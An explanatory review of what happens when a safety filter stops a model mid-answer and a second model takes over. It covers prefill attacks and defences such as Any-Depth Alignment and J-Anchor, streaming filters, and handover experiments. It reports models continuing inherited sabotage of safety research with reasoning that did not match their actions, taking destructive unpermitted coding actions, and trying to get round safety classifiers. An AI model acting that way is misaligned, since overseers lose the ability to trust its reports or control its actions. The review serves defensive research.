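Any-Depth Alignment, the main method Zhang and colleagues set out to test, does not require retraining the model. Safety training teaches a model to refuse immediately after the tokens that open an assistant message, so the method inserts these tokens again in the middle of an answer. Because the inserted tokens come after the harmful text, the model can take that text into account.

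In the first version, the software pauses at regular intervals and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the assistant marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the answer. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and lets the model continue the original answer.

In the second version, a probe on the hidden states at the inserted marker determines whether the model stops, so the model writes nothing extra. Zhang and colleagues found that such probes distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes on the last word the model had written were much less accurate.

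After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B almost never refused to continue. The version that looks for a written refusal raised its refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, and the probe raised it to nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time with the written-refusal version. The probe adds about 25 milliseconds per check, while a separate guard model of similar size took almost half a second to check a 10,000-token answer.

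Of these repairs, Any-Depth Alignment would be the easiest to adapt to a handover. A service could run the check once, on the partial output, before the second model writes anything. Zhang and colleagues' test resembles a handover, since a different model wrote the long harmful text. The probe needs access to the second model's hidden states, which the company running that model can read but outside developers usually cannot.

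Its effect on harmless answers is less certain. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and reported false alarms on 6.2% of XSTest requests for the first version and 0.4% for the probe. The model wrote its own answers in these tests, and they did not test harmless text from another model.

### Fail-closed alignment

Engineers call a system fail-closed if it defaults to the safe state when a part breaks, like a valve that shuts when the power goes out. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models fails open, because removing one direction is enough to disable it. Their method trains a model to refuse in several independent ways, by repeating these steps up to ten times:

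1. Find a direction that the model currently depends on to refuse.
2. Remove it, and all the directions found in earlier rounds, from every layer while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests without them, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six attacks that disguise or alter the request. After training, the attacks' average success rate was 1.6%, and the rate had fallen by more than 90% for each model. On 50 harmless XSTest requests, the share answered rose from 94% to 96% for Qwen2.5-14B, but fell from 98% to 92% for Llama-3-8B, from 100% to 76% for Gemma-2-9B, and from 72% to 46% for Llama-2-7B.

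The results for prefill varied much more across models. With openings of 5 to 25 tokens, the average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% for both Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B, but it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama-3-8B, which alone accounts for about 17 of the remaining 21.7 percentage points.

The method had worked best against disguised requests on Llama-3-8B, where their average success rate was 0.5%. The model's refusals were also highly redundant. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten of the directions they had found, it still gave harmful answers to only 1% of plain harmful requests. Neither the method nor this redundancy protected the model once an answer had begun. Kwon's results may explain why. If an opening works through ordinary continuation, extra ways to refuse at the start of an answer may have little influence later. Coalson and Hong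 conclude that some models may need training aimed at prefill.

An average across models is weak evidence about the particular model that takes over in a handover. A company that chose its fallback model for resisting disguised requests could have chosen the one worst at stopping partway through an answer. Coalson and Hong's openings were also no longer than 25 tokens.

### J-Anchor

Yang and colleagues developed J-Anchor to stop the refusal signal from fading. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a hidden state into the words that state makes the model more likely to produce. Yang and colleagues derive directions for refusal and for harmfulness from lists of words such as "sorry" and "illegal".

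The software reads both signals at the assistant marker, before the model has processed any of the supplied answer. If neither is clearly above the level for harmless requests, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for each refusal direction:

target = ρ × max(refusal signal, harmfulness signal)

Here ρ is a strength setting of 2 or 3, depending on the model. As the model reads the supplied text and then writes, the software tops up any refusal direction that has fallen below its target. During writing, the software does this only if the signal has also dropped below its level at the marker.

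Yang and colleagues tested four open models with a short fixed opening and with 500-token beginnings. A version of Gemma-3-27B without safeguards, larger than any of the four, wrote the long beginnings. On one set of 313 harmful requests, the long beginnings succeeded about 90% of the time without the defence. With the defence, the success rate was 0% for Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, 0.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.5% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. But when the team applied the correction to every request, including harmless ones, Qwen3.5-4B's score on one mathematics test fell from 87% to 43%.

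The method depends on the model recognising a harmful request before the answer starts. Yang and colleagues tested this with Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful subject gradually over several messages, and added a 500-token beginning to the final answer. The method reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen3.5-4B from 89% to 14%. The correction switched on in 84 of the 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. It never switched on in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer.

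A fallback would test this weakness, because a request that has got past the first model is more likely than usual to be disguised. J-Anchor also sets its target without using the partial answer. If a harmless biology question sounds dangerous, J-Anchor pushes the second model towards refusal even when the partial answer is clearly harmless.

J-Anchor and Any-Depth Alignment both rely on the second model's own ability to recognise harm. The long beginnings in these tests answered openly harmful requests, which small models recognise easily. If the second model lacks the knowledge to recognise the danger in a stronger first model's text, there is no signal to restore or detect.

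### Stopping harmless answers

A repaired model that stops harmless answers a second time would defeat the purpose of a fallback. Yang and colleagues compared several of the repairs on the same models, and had two automatic graders judge most of the replies to harmless requests:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers after 500 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B: XSTest requests refused (two graders) | Qwen3.5-4B: harmful answers after 500 tokens | Qwen3.5-4B: XSTest requests refused (two graders) |
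|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8% / 7% | 92% | 6% / 4% |
| Recovery training | 60% | 10% / not given | 7% | 9% / not given |
| Any-Depth Alignment, written refusal | 6% | 41% / 12% | 0% | 48% / 20% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 0.3% | 8% / 7% | 1% | 41% / 5% |
| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 8% / 7% | 0% | 6% / 7% |

The graders disagree most about Any-Depth Alignment. With the probe, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly refused 41% of the requests by one grader's count and 5% by the other's. The probe's quality may also matter. The one Zhang and colleagues released for Llama-3.1-8B added almost no refusals, but Yang and colleagues had to train their own for Qwen3.5-4B. J-Anchor looks best overall in a comparison run by its own developers, but it raised Gemma 4 E4B's wrongful refusals on XSTest from 12% to 16% by one grader's count and from 9% to 16% by the other's.

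XSTest is harder than ordinary use, since its requests are meant to provoke mistaken refusals. But blocked answers are also unusual, because a classifier has already judged them suspicious. More importantly, Yang and colleagues sent the harmless requests without a begun answer. Kwon came closer to a fallback by beginning the answers to harmless requests with the short phrase of agreement. Restoring the refusal state then raised refusals from 12% to 18%. A full test would use harmless partial answers written by another model, on subjects that tend to set off classifiers.

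In the earlier invented example, the second model completed 10 of the 100 harmful answers and wrongly refused 45 of the 900 harmless ones (5%) when it restarted them. When it continued them instead, it completed 60 and wrongly refused 9. A repaired model that continues answers is therefore better than a plain restart only if it completes about 10 harmful answers or fewer and wrongly stops fewer than 45 harmless ones. At the 16% rate that J-Anchor reached on XSTest with Gemma 4, it would wrongly stop 144 of the 900.

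Instead of refusing after a warning partway through an answer, the service could discard the partial output and have the second model start over. Suppose a check triggers a restart for 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 15% of the harmless ones, and lets the second model continue the rest. At the rates in the example, the second model would complete 15 harmful answers, 9 after a restart and 6 by continuing. It would wrongly refuse about 14 harmless ones, far fewer than if it restarted every answer. The harmful answers that the check misses may be the ones the second model is most likely to finish, but even if it finished all ten, the total would be 19 instead of 60.

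## Experiments in which one model takes over from another

An AI agent working through a long task builds up a trajectory, a record of its messages, tool calls and results. If a service switches models partway, the new model reads that record as its own past, including any mistakes or misconduct. It can then take on the earlier model's goals or habits as well as its unfinished answer.

Several teams have tested what happens when a model continues from a record of behaviour it did not produce. In each experiment, the researchers chose where to switch models, and no safety filter stopped an answer partway. The results show how much bad behaviour persists after a change of model, but not how often a second model finishes a harmful answer.

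### A trading agent that changes models

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal. Their agents managed a fictional hedge fund in a simulation from an earlier study. The system prompt set the goal of maximising profit, which was incompatible with reducing emissions in the simulation. Stakeholders sent emails pressing the agent to put the environment first, and praised it if it did.

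Menon and colleagues calculated drift at each step t from the fund's holdings:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Sₜ − Mₜ) / Tₜ

Here S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total budget. Drift is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when all of it works against the goal. If the agent has invested the whole budget, drift is the share in stocks that work against the goal. The formula uses only the current holdings, so a model that takes over a bad portfolio can bring drift back to 0 by selling.

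GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, drifted under this pressure. The newer models stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps when they ran the fund from the start. These were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the last two tested both with and without reasoning.

The researchers then gave each newer model the same 30-step run, in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and had the model continue for 10 more steps with the same goal and pressure. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Gemini usually made the drift worse. Claude and Gemini with reasoning usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

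Most models' results varied a lot across the 10 runs, and Menon and colleagues conclude that small changes in the record can determine whether a model resists. The wording of the system prompt also mattered. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks the fund already held, had to serve the goal.

The newer models in the experiment were more capable than GPT-4o-mini, whereas a safety fallback often hands over to a weaker model. If strong models can pick up bad behaviour from a weak one, the reverse may well happen too, but Menon and colleagues did not test it. The models' developers have since released successors to all of them.

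### Inherited holdings and inherited habits

In a second version of the task, the agent had instructions in its system prompt to minimise emissions at first and switch to pursuing profit once it passed a certain threshold. GPT-4o-mini ran the 32 steps of the first phase and the next 10 steps, when it should have been pursuing profit. A newer model then took over for 10 steps.

Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift. Most of the others identified profit as the new goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. When the first phase lasted 16 steps instead of 32, most models drifted less, and Gemini with reasoning also recovered fully.

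Suppose a fund of $100 million has $80 million in environmental stocks when the new model takes over. The model invests the other $20 million correctly and sells nothing. Its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (20 − 80)/100 = 0.8, the same as for a model that deliberately kept 80% of the fund in the wrong stocks.

Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as drift because the system prompt explicitly covered the whole budget. But the new model inherited both a portfolio and a record of another model's decisions, and the score cannot separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by giving the new model the same portfolio in a fresh conversation. The distinction matters for a handover because a service can delete text from the record but cannot undo a purchase or recall an email the first model sent.

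A record of a model's own earlier actions can also keep it from adopting a new goal. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions and let the same model continue for 10 steps. A model counted as having switched if its average drift from the old goal was above 0.8. Qwen3-235B and Claude without reasoning consistently failed to switch. Claude with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

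Menon and colleagues had expected models to be influenced more by their own messages than by another model's. This test does not settle whether they are, because it changed the instructions, while the first takeover kept them the same. It does show that a model can follow a record against its instructions even when the model stays the same.

Researchers also checked whether models that put the system prompt above a user's wishes resisted drift better. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had drifted badly after the takeover. The Gemini models usually followed the user, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen. A company could not rely on a short test of this kind to choose a second model for long tasks.

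### A hospital queue

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments with agents that ordered the queue in an emergency room. In the system prompt, they instructed the agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. To pressure the agents to treat the sickest first instead, they gave critical patients a 20% chance of dying at each step and included messages from the hospital's administration. They measured drift as the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest possible number of such pairs.

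Models inherited much less drift here. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The table compares the models' behaviour in the four main tests:

| Model | Trading: takeover under pressure | Trading: takeover after a change of goal (32 steps) | Trading: own record, new goal | Hospital: takeover under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Recovered | Switched | Recovered |
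| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Not consistently | Switched | Recovered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Partly | Not consistently | Switched | Recovered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | Drifted further | Not consistently | Switched | Recovered |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Partly | Not consistently | Usually switched | Recovered |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | Some drift | Not consistently | Did not switch | Recovered |
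| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Not consistently | Did not switch | Some drift remained |

Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund, which offers more tools and possible actions. The length of the simulation or the models' values may also have contributed. A queue may also be easier to correct, since patients keep leaving it, while a stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

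The hospital test is an awkward measure of safety, because many people would prefer the "drifted" behaviour of treating the sickest patients first. A low score there shows that a model followed its instructions despite the record, but not that it would reject a harmful course of action someone else had begun.

### Continuing sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied a more serious kind of inherited behaviour, the undermining of safety research. Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5. The model worked as a research agent inside an AI company, where it had opportunities to undermine such research. In one set of tests it started from scratch, and in another it received a synthetic record in which it had already begun to undermine the research.

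Mythos 5 did not compromise any research when it started from scratch. When it had to continue a record of sabotage, it did so more often than the three models the institute used for comparison:

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Of those cases, actions did not match reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 14% | 69% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 15% |
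| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0% |

The last column covers only records that included reasoning. The institute treats a mismatch between reasoning and output as a sign of covert behaviour. For every model except Mythos 5, the figures in that column come from the 1% or 2% of cases in which the model continued, so they may be based on very few examples.

The institute gives three reasons for concern. If a model begins to misbehave in real use, for example because it misunderstood what the user wanted or because a small transgression led to a larger one, the misbehaviour will last longer if the model tends to continue what it has started. A misaligned copy of a model could also spread its behaviour by writing text into other copies' records. And a model that readily continues sabotage might be more likely to start something similar elsewhere, although the institute does not know whether the two tendencies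 are related.

It also describes substantial limits. The model may never come across the inserted actions in real use. The tests cover only sabotage of research, in a limited range of scenarios. All four models could tell the tests from real use when asked, so a low rate might mean that a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 1.3% of the continuation tests, but a model can suspect this without mentioning it.

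The comparison is fairly encouraging for Anthropic's fallback. Opus 4.8, which takes over Fable 5's blocked cybersecurity requests, continued the sabotage only 1% of the time. But the tests did not include a user asking for something dangerous, so they don't show how Opus 4.8 treats a partial answer that the user wants finished.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which takes over Fable 5's blocked biology requests, also includes alignment tests by the institute. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test the next major model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release.

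### Sessions cut before the damage

The institute used synthetic records, but Anthropic has also tested takeovers with records of real work. According to the June card, Anthropic searched its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, for cases where a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, changing a live database or bypassing automatic checks on code. Anthropic cut each record just before the destructive action and had several models continue from there for up to eight actions.

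The models worked in a simulation. If a model opened a file that the original session had used, it received the real contents. For other tool calls, Claude Opus 4.7 generated a plausible result, using a long description of the original environment to stay consistent. Opus 4.7 also scored the actions from 0 to 10 for destructiveness and related qualities, without seeing the model's reasoning or comments. Earlier trials had shown that eight actions were enough, because the first destructive command came after the eighth in under 2% of runs.

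Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, but its destructive actions tended to do wider damage, for instance by changing a shared database instead of local code. Opus 4.8 acted destructively less often than either, and its destructive actions had less impact than Mythos 5's. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to overeagerness in Mythos 5, which more often bypassed safeguards or went beyond the user's request. Overall, Anthropic flags destructive behaviour in only 1–2% of sessions.

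### Why the author of the record matters

In earlier experiments of this kind, Anthropic had noticed that a model was more likely to act destructively when it continued its own record. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a higher rate of destructive actions on records it had begun itself. Anthropic attributes this to a selection effect, because the researchers kept only records in which the model that began them had already misbehaved. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that models trust their own text more.

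An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Models A and B each work through the same 1,000 situations. Each model has 100 risky situations, in which it acts destructively 40% of the time, and it never does so in the rest. Only 20 situations are risky for both models.

Researchers collect the 40 or so records in which model A did damage and run both models again from just before the damage. A does damage in 40% of the reruns. B does damage in only 8%, because only about a fifth of the records contain a situation in which B is also prone to do damage. A looks five times as destructive as B, even though the two models did damage equally often in the original 1,000 situations.

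If the researchers also collect B's records, the figures are reversed for that set. Averaging the two sets gives each model 24%, which correctly shows them as equal. Anthropic similarly averaged its results across records begun by different Mythos and Opus versions. Averaging does not fully correct the score of a model that began none of the records. In the example, a model C that shared 20 tempting situations with A and 20 with B would score 8% and look safer than it is.

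Averaging makes the comparison between models fairer, but it mixes two kinds of test that a study of handovers would keep apart. In some tests a model continues its own record, which measures whether it repeats its mistake, and in others it takes over another model's record. Because Anthropic's published averages combine the two, they don't show how often a particular model did damage after taking over from a particular predecessor.

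The selection effect also suggests an advantage to switching models. At the point where A failed, running A again led to damage 40% of the time, while handing over to B led to damage 8% of the time. A second model with different weaknesses is less likely to make the same mistake. Switching helps less when the models share more weaknesses, and two models from the same company may share many.

The advantage may also shrink once the harm has begun. Anthropic's records stopped before the destructive action, so the new model could still avoid it altogether, which is not always possible after a classifier block.

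### A model's own text

The selection effect can make it seem that models follow their own text more readily. Other researchers have tested directly whether models process their own text differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain a model is about the next token while it reads different texts. Their measure is entropy:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 if two tokens have half each.

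Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Llama-3.1-70B showed this gap whether the text was in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside any chat format, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed no such gap.

The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also followed one open model, OLMo-3, through the stages of its training. The gap first appeared when the model learned from example answers, but at that stage only in the assistant's turn. Later training on preferences extended it to other positions.

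A model's plans for its answer also affect its uncertainty. Chat models often choose a topic before they write the first word. G. and Lindsey began a chat model's answer with "Haggis is" after two different requests, one to describe haggis and one to think of any food. The model was less certain about the rest of its answer after the second request, when it had probably planned to write about something else. Seven other pairs of prompts gave the same result.

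A second model may therefore be less certain how to continue another model's answer than its own. This does not make it more likely to refuse, because the uncertainty might be between several equally helpful ways to finish the sentence. G. and Lindsey suggest that this internal signal could be used to defend against prefill attacks, but they did not build such a defence.

A model appears to use a different process when asked whether someone else began its answer. After Llama-3.1-70B had written its answer, but before it said whether someone else had begun it, G. and Lindsey changed how the model had stored the user's request. The model usually stopped reporting an opening they had supplied as foreign if the altered request matched it. It could also wrongly report that someone had supplied the beginning of an answer it had written freely, if the altered request did not match that answer.

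The model activity that reversed these verdicts was separate from the activity that tracked surprise and uncertainty. The model seems to compare its answer with what it had intended only when it needs to give a verdict. A second model in a fallback normally isn't asked for one, so it may never make the comparison. These experiments used simple questions and models well behind the current best. They did not include agents, whose records mix their own text with files and search results.

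Knowing who wrote a text could also affect how a model judges it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card describes a test in which Claude models graded records of unacceptable behaviour. Each model saw the same records labelled as Claude's and as another leading model's. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when the records were labelled as Claude's, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. A bias that small would rarely matter if one Claude model had to judge another's partial output during a fallback.

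### Noticing that a record is foreign

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on harmless preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of inserted texts that opposed its own view, depending on where the text was inserted. It never misidentified its own answers as inserted. Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked, and the most effective approach raised it to 95% for text inserted into the model's reasoning.

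An unfamiliar style mainly helped models notice that inserted text was not their own, while a view they did not hold mainly led them back to their usual answer. When researchers imitated a model's own style, it noticed fewer insertions. Both cues could be weak in a fallback from one Claude model to another, because the two may write alike and the second may agree with what the first was saying.

The team then used records of seriously misaligned behaviour, similar to those in the institute's continuation test. After each model had continued a record, they asked whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not in 88% of cases. The test included no real misconduct by Opus 4.5, because such records are hard to obtain, so the result does not show whether the model can tell its own misconduct from another model's. A model that denied writing any misconduct, including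 its own, would have scored just as well.

Tests on ordinary work suggest that this is a real problem. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled nearly all the programming records it was shown as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label a record as their own if the work had succeeded. Some models also relied on accidental clues. The testing software had left hidden tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited those tags as evidence that the messages were not its own.

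In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations, with some assistant messages replaced by text from another source, and asked them to pick out the replacements. Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, the models almost never mentioned that a message was foreign, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

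Such recognition is a problem for someone testing a model's alignment. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 may have continued the institute's sabotage records so rarely partly because they recognised the records as someone else's. If so, their 1% rates would not show what they would do after starting the sabotage themselves. In a handover, though, the text does come from another model, and a second model that stopped for this reason would be safer.

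A service could encourage this by telling the second model that another model wrote the text. When Wang and colleagues warned models in advance that text might be inserted, the models noticed and resisted more insertions, but also disowned more of their own text. Such mistakes would matter less in a fallback, where the service knows which model wrote each part. The greater risk is that the second model would abandon harmless answers too. Wang and colleagues did not test a warning with harmful answers or real partial outputs.

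They also did not measure whether one Claude model can recognise another's work on ordinary tasks. When they tested a Claude model on those tasks, they left out messages written by other Claude models, so the tests did not cover what happens in Anthropic's fallback, where one Claude model takes over from another.

### Goals, actions and answers

A model that resists one kind of inheritance can still be vulnerable to another. In the Huawei team's experiment on begun answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 3% of harmful requests when its reply began with a short agreement, yet it took on some of GPT-4o-mini's drift in the trading task. Buying the wrong stocks does not resemble the requests that safety training teaches models to refuse. To avoid the drift, a model would have to keep track of its goal and detect that the record conflicted with its instructions, which has little to do with recognising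 dangerous content.

An agent that takes over a trajectory also has more chances to change course than a model that continues a half-written answer. The agent starts a new turn at every step and can reconsider its goal each time, and the better results for most reasoning models suggest that this helps. A model that continues a half-written answer does not start a new turn. Good behaviour after taking over an agent's task is therefore weak evidence that a model would stop a harmful answer partway.

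The agent experiments are more directly relevant to what happens after a fallback, because the second model usually stays in place for later turns and works from a history that the first model largely wrote. If the first model had misread the user's goal or begun to exceed its permissions, the second could continue in the same way. Menon and colleagues advise developers to monitor the history closely when several agents share a long task.

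A restart protects less when an agent is working through many steps than when a model is writing a single answer. If a classifier stops an agent during its thirty-first step, restarting that step removes the unfinished text, but the second model still reads the first thirty steps, which is as much as the new models inherited in the trading experiment. To remove that influence, the service would have to leave out or summarise the earlier steps, and the second model might then repeat work or lack information it needs.

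## Tests of filters and of whole systems

A second model can continue only what the first model had written before the filter stopped it. The faster the filter acts, the less text the second model receives and the less the reader has already seen.

### Text written before the stop

Suppose the harmful part of an answer begins at token b and the filter stops the answer at token s. The detection delay is s − b, and the partial output is s tokens long. If the service shows each token as soon as it is written, the reader has seen all s tokens. If it holds back the latest w tokens, the reader has seen only the first s − w tokens, and none of the harmful part if w is at least as large as the detection delay. Holding back tokens also makes the answer appear later, by two seconds if w is 100 and the model writes 50 tokens a second.

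A service could cut the same w tokens from the partial output before passing it to the second model. This could remove the harmful text, but the second model might still be less likely to refuse, because the remaining text would still begin a compliant answer. Qi and colleagues found that even a few such tokens can weaken refusal.

Some filters check each token as the model writes it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a filter with two versions. One reads a finished text and writes out a verdict. The other, for streaming, uses a small classifier on top of a language model to label the text safe, controversial or unsafe at every new token.

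Checking every token gives a filter many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would stop almost 10% of harmless answers that were 1,000 tokens long. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but a streaming filter still needs a way to ignore a single doubtful token. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but the filter then takes longer to stop a harmful answer.

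*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) measures how early a filter can judge an answer. Its streaming content monitor was trained on about 29,000 requests and answers with labels on individual tokens. After reading an average of 18% of each answer, the monitor scored above 0.95 on macro F1, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It was about as accurate as filters that read the whole answer.

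Even a filter this fast would leave the second model with plenty of text. For a harmful answer of the length used in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 18% is about 630 tokens, and 25 tokens were enough to suppress most refusals in the open models they tested. The percentage may not hold for such long answers, but the filter would have to be far faster to stop an answer before its opening could affect the second model. Its main benefit is preventing most of the answer from reaching the reader.

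A filter that scores 0.95 may also stop far more harmless answers than harmful ones in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rare. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful answers and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones, and one answer in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 answers, it would stop nine or ten harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones.

### Filters that read the whole exchange

Other filters read the answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, uses this design because the company's earlier filters judged answers in isolation and could miss harm that depended on context. For example, a list of quantities may look harmless without the question it answers.

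Reading the whole exchange takes more computing power, so the system works in stages. A classifier that needs little computing power checks all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. This takes a fortieth of the computing power used by a single classifier that reads whole exchanges. The system performed well in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, the filter in the last example would stop about five harmless answers instead of 500.

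Screening the whole exchange also suits a continuation, because the new text may look dangerous only when read with the partial output. But the low-compute stage can include probes that read a model's hidden states. A probe trained on the first model's hidden states would not normally work on the second's, so the service would need a separate probe for each model.

The 0.05% rate does not apply to Fable, whose classifiers cover more topics and have a wide safety margin. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic also chose a wider margin for Opus 5.5 and describes that margin as temporary.

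A filter with a wide margin reacts to the topic, so it can stop an answer before it contains anything dangerous. The partial output handed to the next model is then shorter and more often harmless. But the filter also stops more harmless answers, which increases the number of fallbacks.

How well a filter works may also depend on the model whose output it checks. When Anthropic monitored the use of its models inside the company, it found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and that Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly. Each model did this in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, while trying to finish a user's task. These cases do not show that either model would disguise a harmful answer to get it past a public filter, but they are a reason to test filters on text from the models they will be used with, including the second model.

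### An audit with fallback switched on

Anthropic runs most of its alignment tests on models without the filters that customers encounter. For Fable 5, it also ran a smaller audit with its production misuse classifiers and fallback active. The investigator was a version of Opus 4.8 trained to be helpful without the usual training against harm. It conducted about 440 investigations of each model, using only scenarios meant to elicit misuse, and could take up to 50 actions per investigation.

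The investigator could go back and try again, so one investigation usually contained many conversations. The audit therefore imitates a persistent user better than a list of single requests does. Anthropic tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, all with the classifiers it was using in early June 2026. When a classifier blocked Fable 5, the test software sent the request to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in more than half of its conversation transcripts, yet the combined system still appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 alone. If taking over from Fable 5 had made Opus 4.8 much more willing to help with harmful requests, the combined system should have done worse than Opus 4.8 alone, unless Fable 5 did very well in the remaining conversations.

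The size of the effect that this result leaves room for can be estimated. Scores in the audit start at 1, the best possible. Let u be the distance of Opus 4.8's average above 1, q the share of Fable 5's cases that fell back, f the average distance above 1 in those cases, and n the average distance in the others. Fable 5 did better overall, so

q × f + (1 − q) × n < u

Since n cannot be negative, f must be less than u/q, and since q is above one half, f is less than 2u. This means that cases with a fallback scored, on average, less than twice as far above the minimum as Opus 4.8 did alone. The estimate is rough because Anthropic scored whole investigations but counted fallbacks by conversation.

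The requests that triggered a fallback were probably more dangerous than average, so Opus 4.8 would probably have scored worse on them than its average even without a handover. This makes a large effect from the handover itself even less likely.

The same reasoning is much weaker for continuations. Suppose half of the cases fell back, and Opus 4.8 continued a partial output in a tenth of those. Continuations would then make up 5% of all cases, and they could score up to 20u above the minimum without pushing Fable 5's average above Opus 4.8's. A serious problem in a small group of cases could therefore go unnoticed in the average. Anthropic does not say how many of the blocks came midway through an answer, or whether the test software passed the partial output to Opus 4.8.

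In this comparison, Fable 5's classifiers, its own refusals and the handover could all have affected the score, whereas the tests of Opus 4.8 used different safeguards and involved no change of model. The audit is good evidence that the whole arrangement was no easier to misuse than Opus 4.8, but it cannot show whether restarting every answer would have been safer.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests provide some indirect evidence about how much a model gains by continuing another model's work. Without the extra classifiers, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing attacks on software. Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detected the subject and handed the work over to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had gained much from what Fable 5 had already done, the combined system should have scored clearly higher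 than Opus 4.8 alone. But a classifier that recognises the subject immediately leaves Opus 4.8 little to continue from, so this result is weaker evidence about stops that come late.

### Newer tests

Anthropic tested the system again for Fable 5.1, with about 720 investigations per model. Either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 took over, depending on the topic. In this audit, fallback made several scores slightly worse, as it had in a similar test of Opus 5.

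This does not contradict the June result, because the comparison was different. In September, Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, whose classifiers could stop a conversation but not hand it to another model. Fallback gives a second model a chance to help with a request after the point where Mythos 5.1's conversation would have ended. It could therefore look slightly worse even if the first model's text had no effect on the second model's answer.

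The classifiers also differed, because Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic says this is why it scored slightly worse on prohibited cyberattacks. The comparison on that measure is therefore weak evidence about fallback.

Anthropic's explanation is that the models that took over were less aligned. This is plausible for Opus 4.8, but it fits Opus 5 less well, because the same system card reports that Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 on overall misaligned behaviour when Anthropic tested the models without fallback. Separate scores for each second model would help test this explanation. If the conversations that Opus 5 took over also got worse, there would have to be another cause, possibly the text it inherited.

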